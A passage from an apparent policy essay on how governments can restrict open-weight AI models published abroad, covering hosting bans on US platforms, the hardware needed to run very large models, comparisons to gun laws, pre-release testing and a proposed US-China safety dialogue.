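Whether a rule is permissive or precautionary can depend on its details. A threshold set so high that no model reaches it is permissive in practice, and a liability rule becomes more precautionary if a developer must buy expensive insurance before publishing anything.

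### Weights published in another country

A government can punish people and companies within its reach, but it cannot make a foreign developer withdraw a model or delete copies on computers abroad. An American ban on a Chinese model would leave the files on Chinese websites, where anyone could download them.

A ban on hosting could still make an open model harder to use. MacCarthy notes that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that all of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would have the most effect on the largest models, because few people own machines that can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Holding them takes at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A ban would have much less effect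 on a small model that runs on a laptop.

MacCarthy compares such a ban to laws against guns and child pornography, which are worth having even though some people break them. The comparison works well for common crimes. A ban that stopped 95% of would-be fraudsters from using a model might prevent most of the fraud. The comparison is weaker for a catastrophe that one capable group could cause, because that group would probably be among the 5% the ban didn't stop.

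Governments can also require tests before a model is sold to their citizens, refuse to buy untested models for public services, and limit the computing power available to foreign developers. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing power, according to CNAS. These measures give foreign developers some reason to be careful, but only the government of the country where a developer works can readily stop it from publishing a model.

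The best open-weight models are Chinese, so for now China has more power than the United States to prevent a dangerous release. MacCarthy therefore wants Washington to offer access to the American market in return for safety tests, and to seek China's cooperation on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. In September, the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne. An agreement to test models before publishing their weights would be a natural subject for that dialogue, since both countries would face the consequences of a release by either country's developers.
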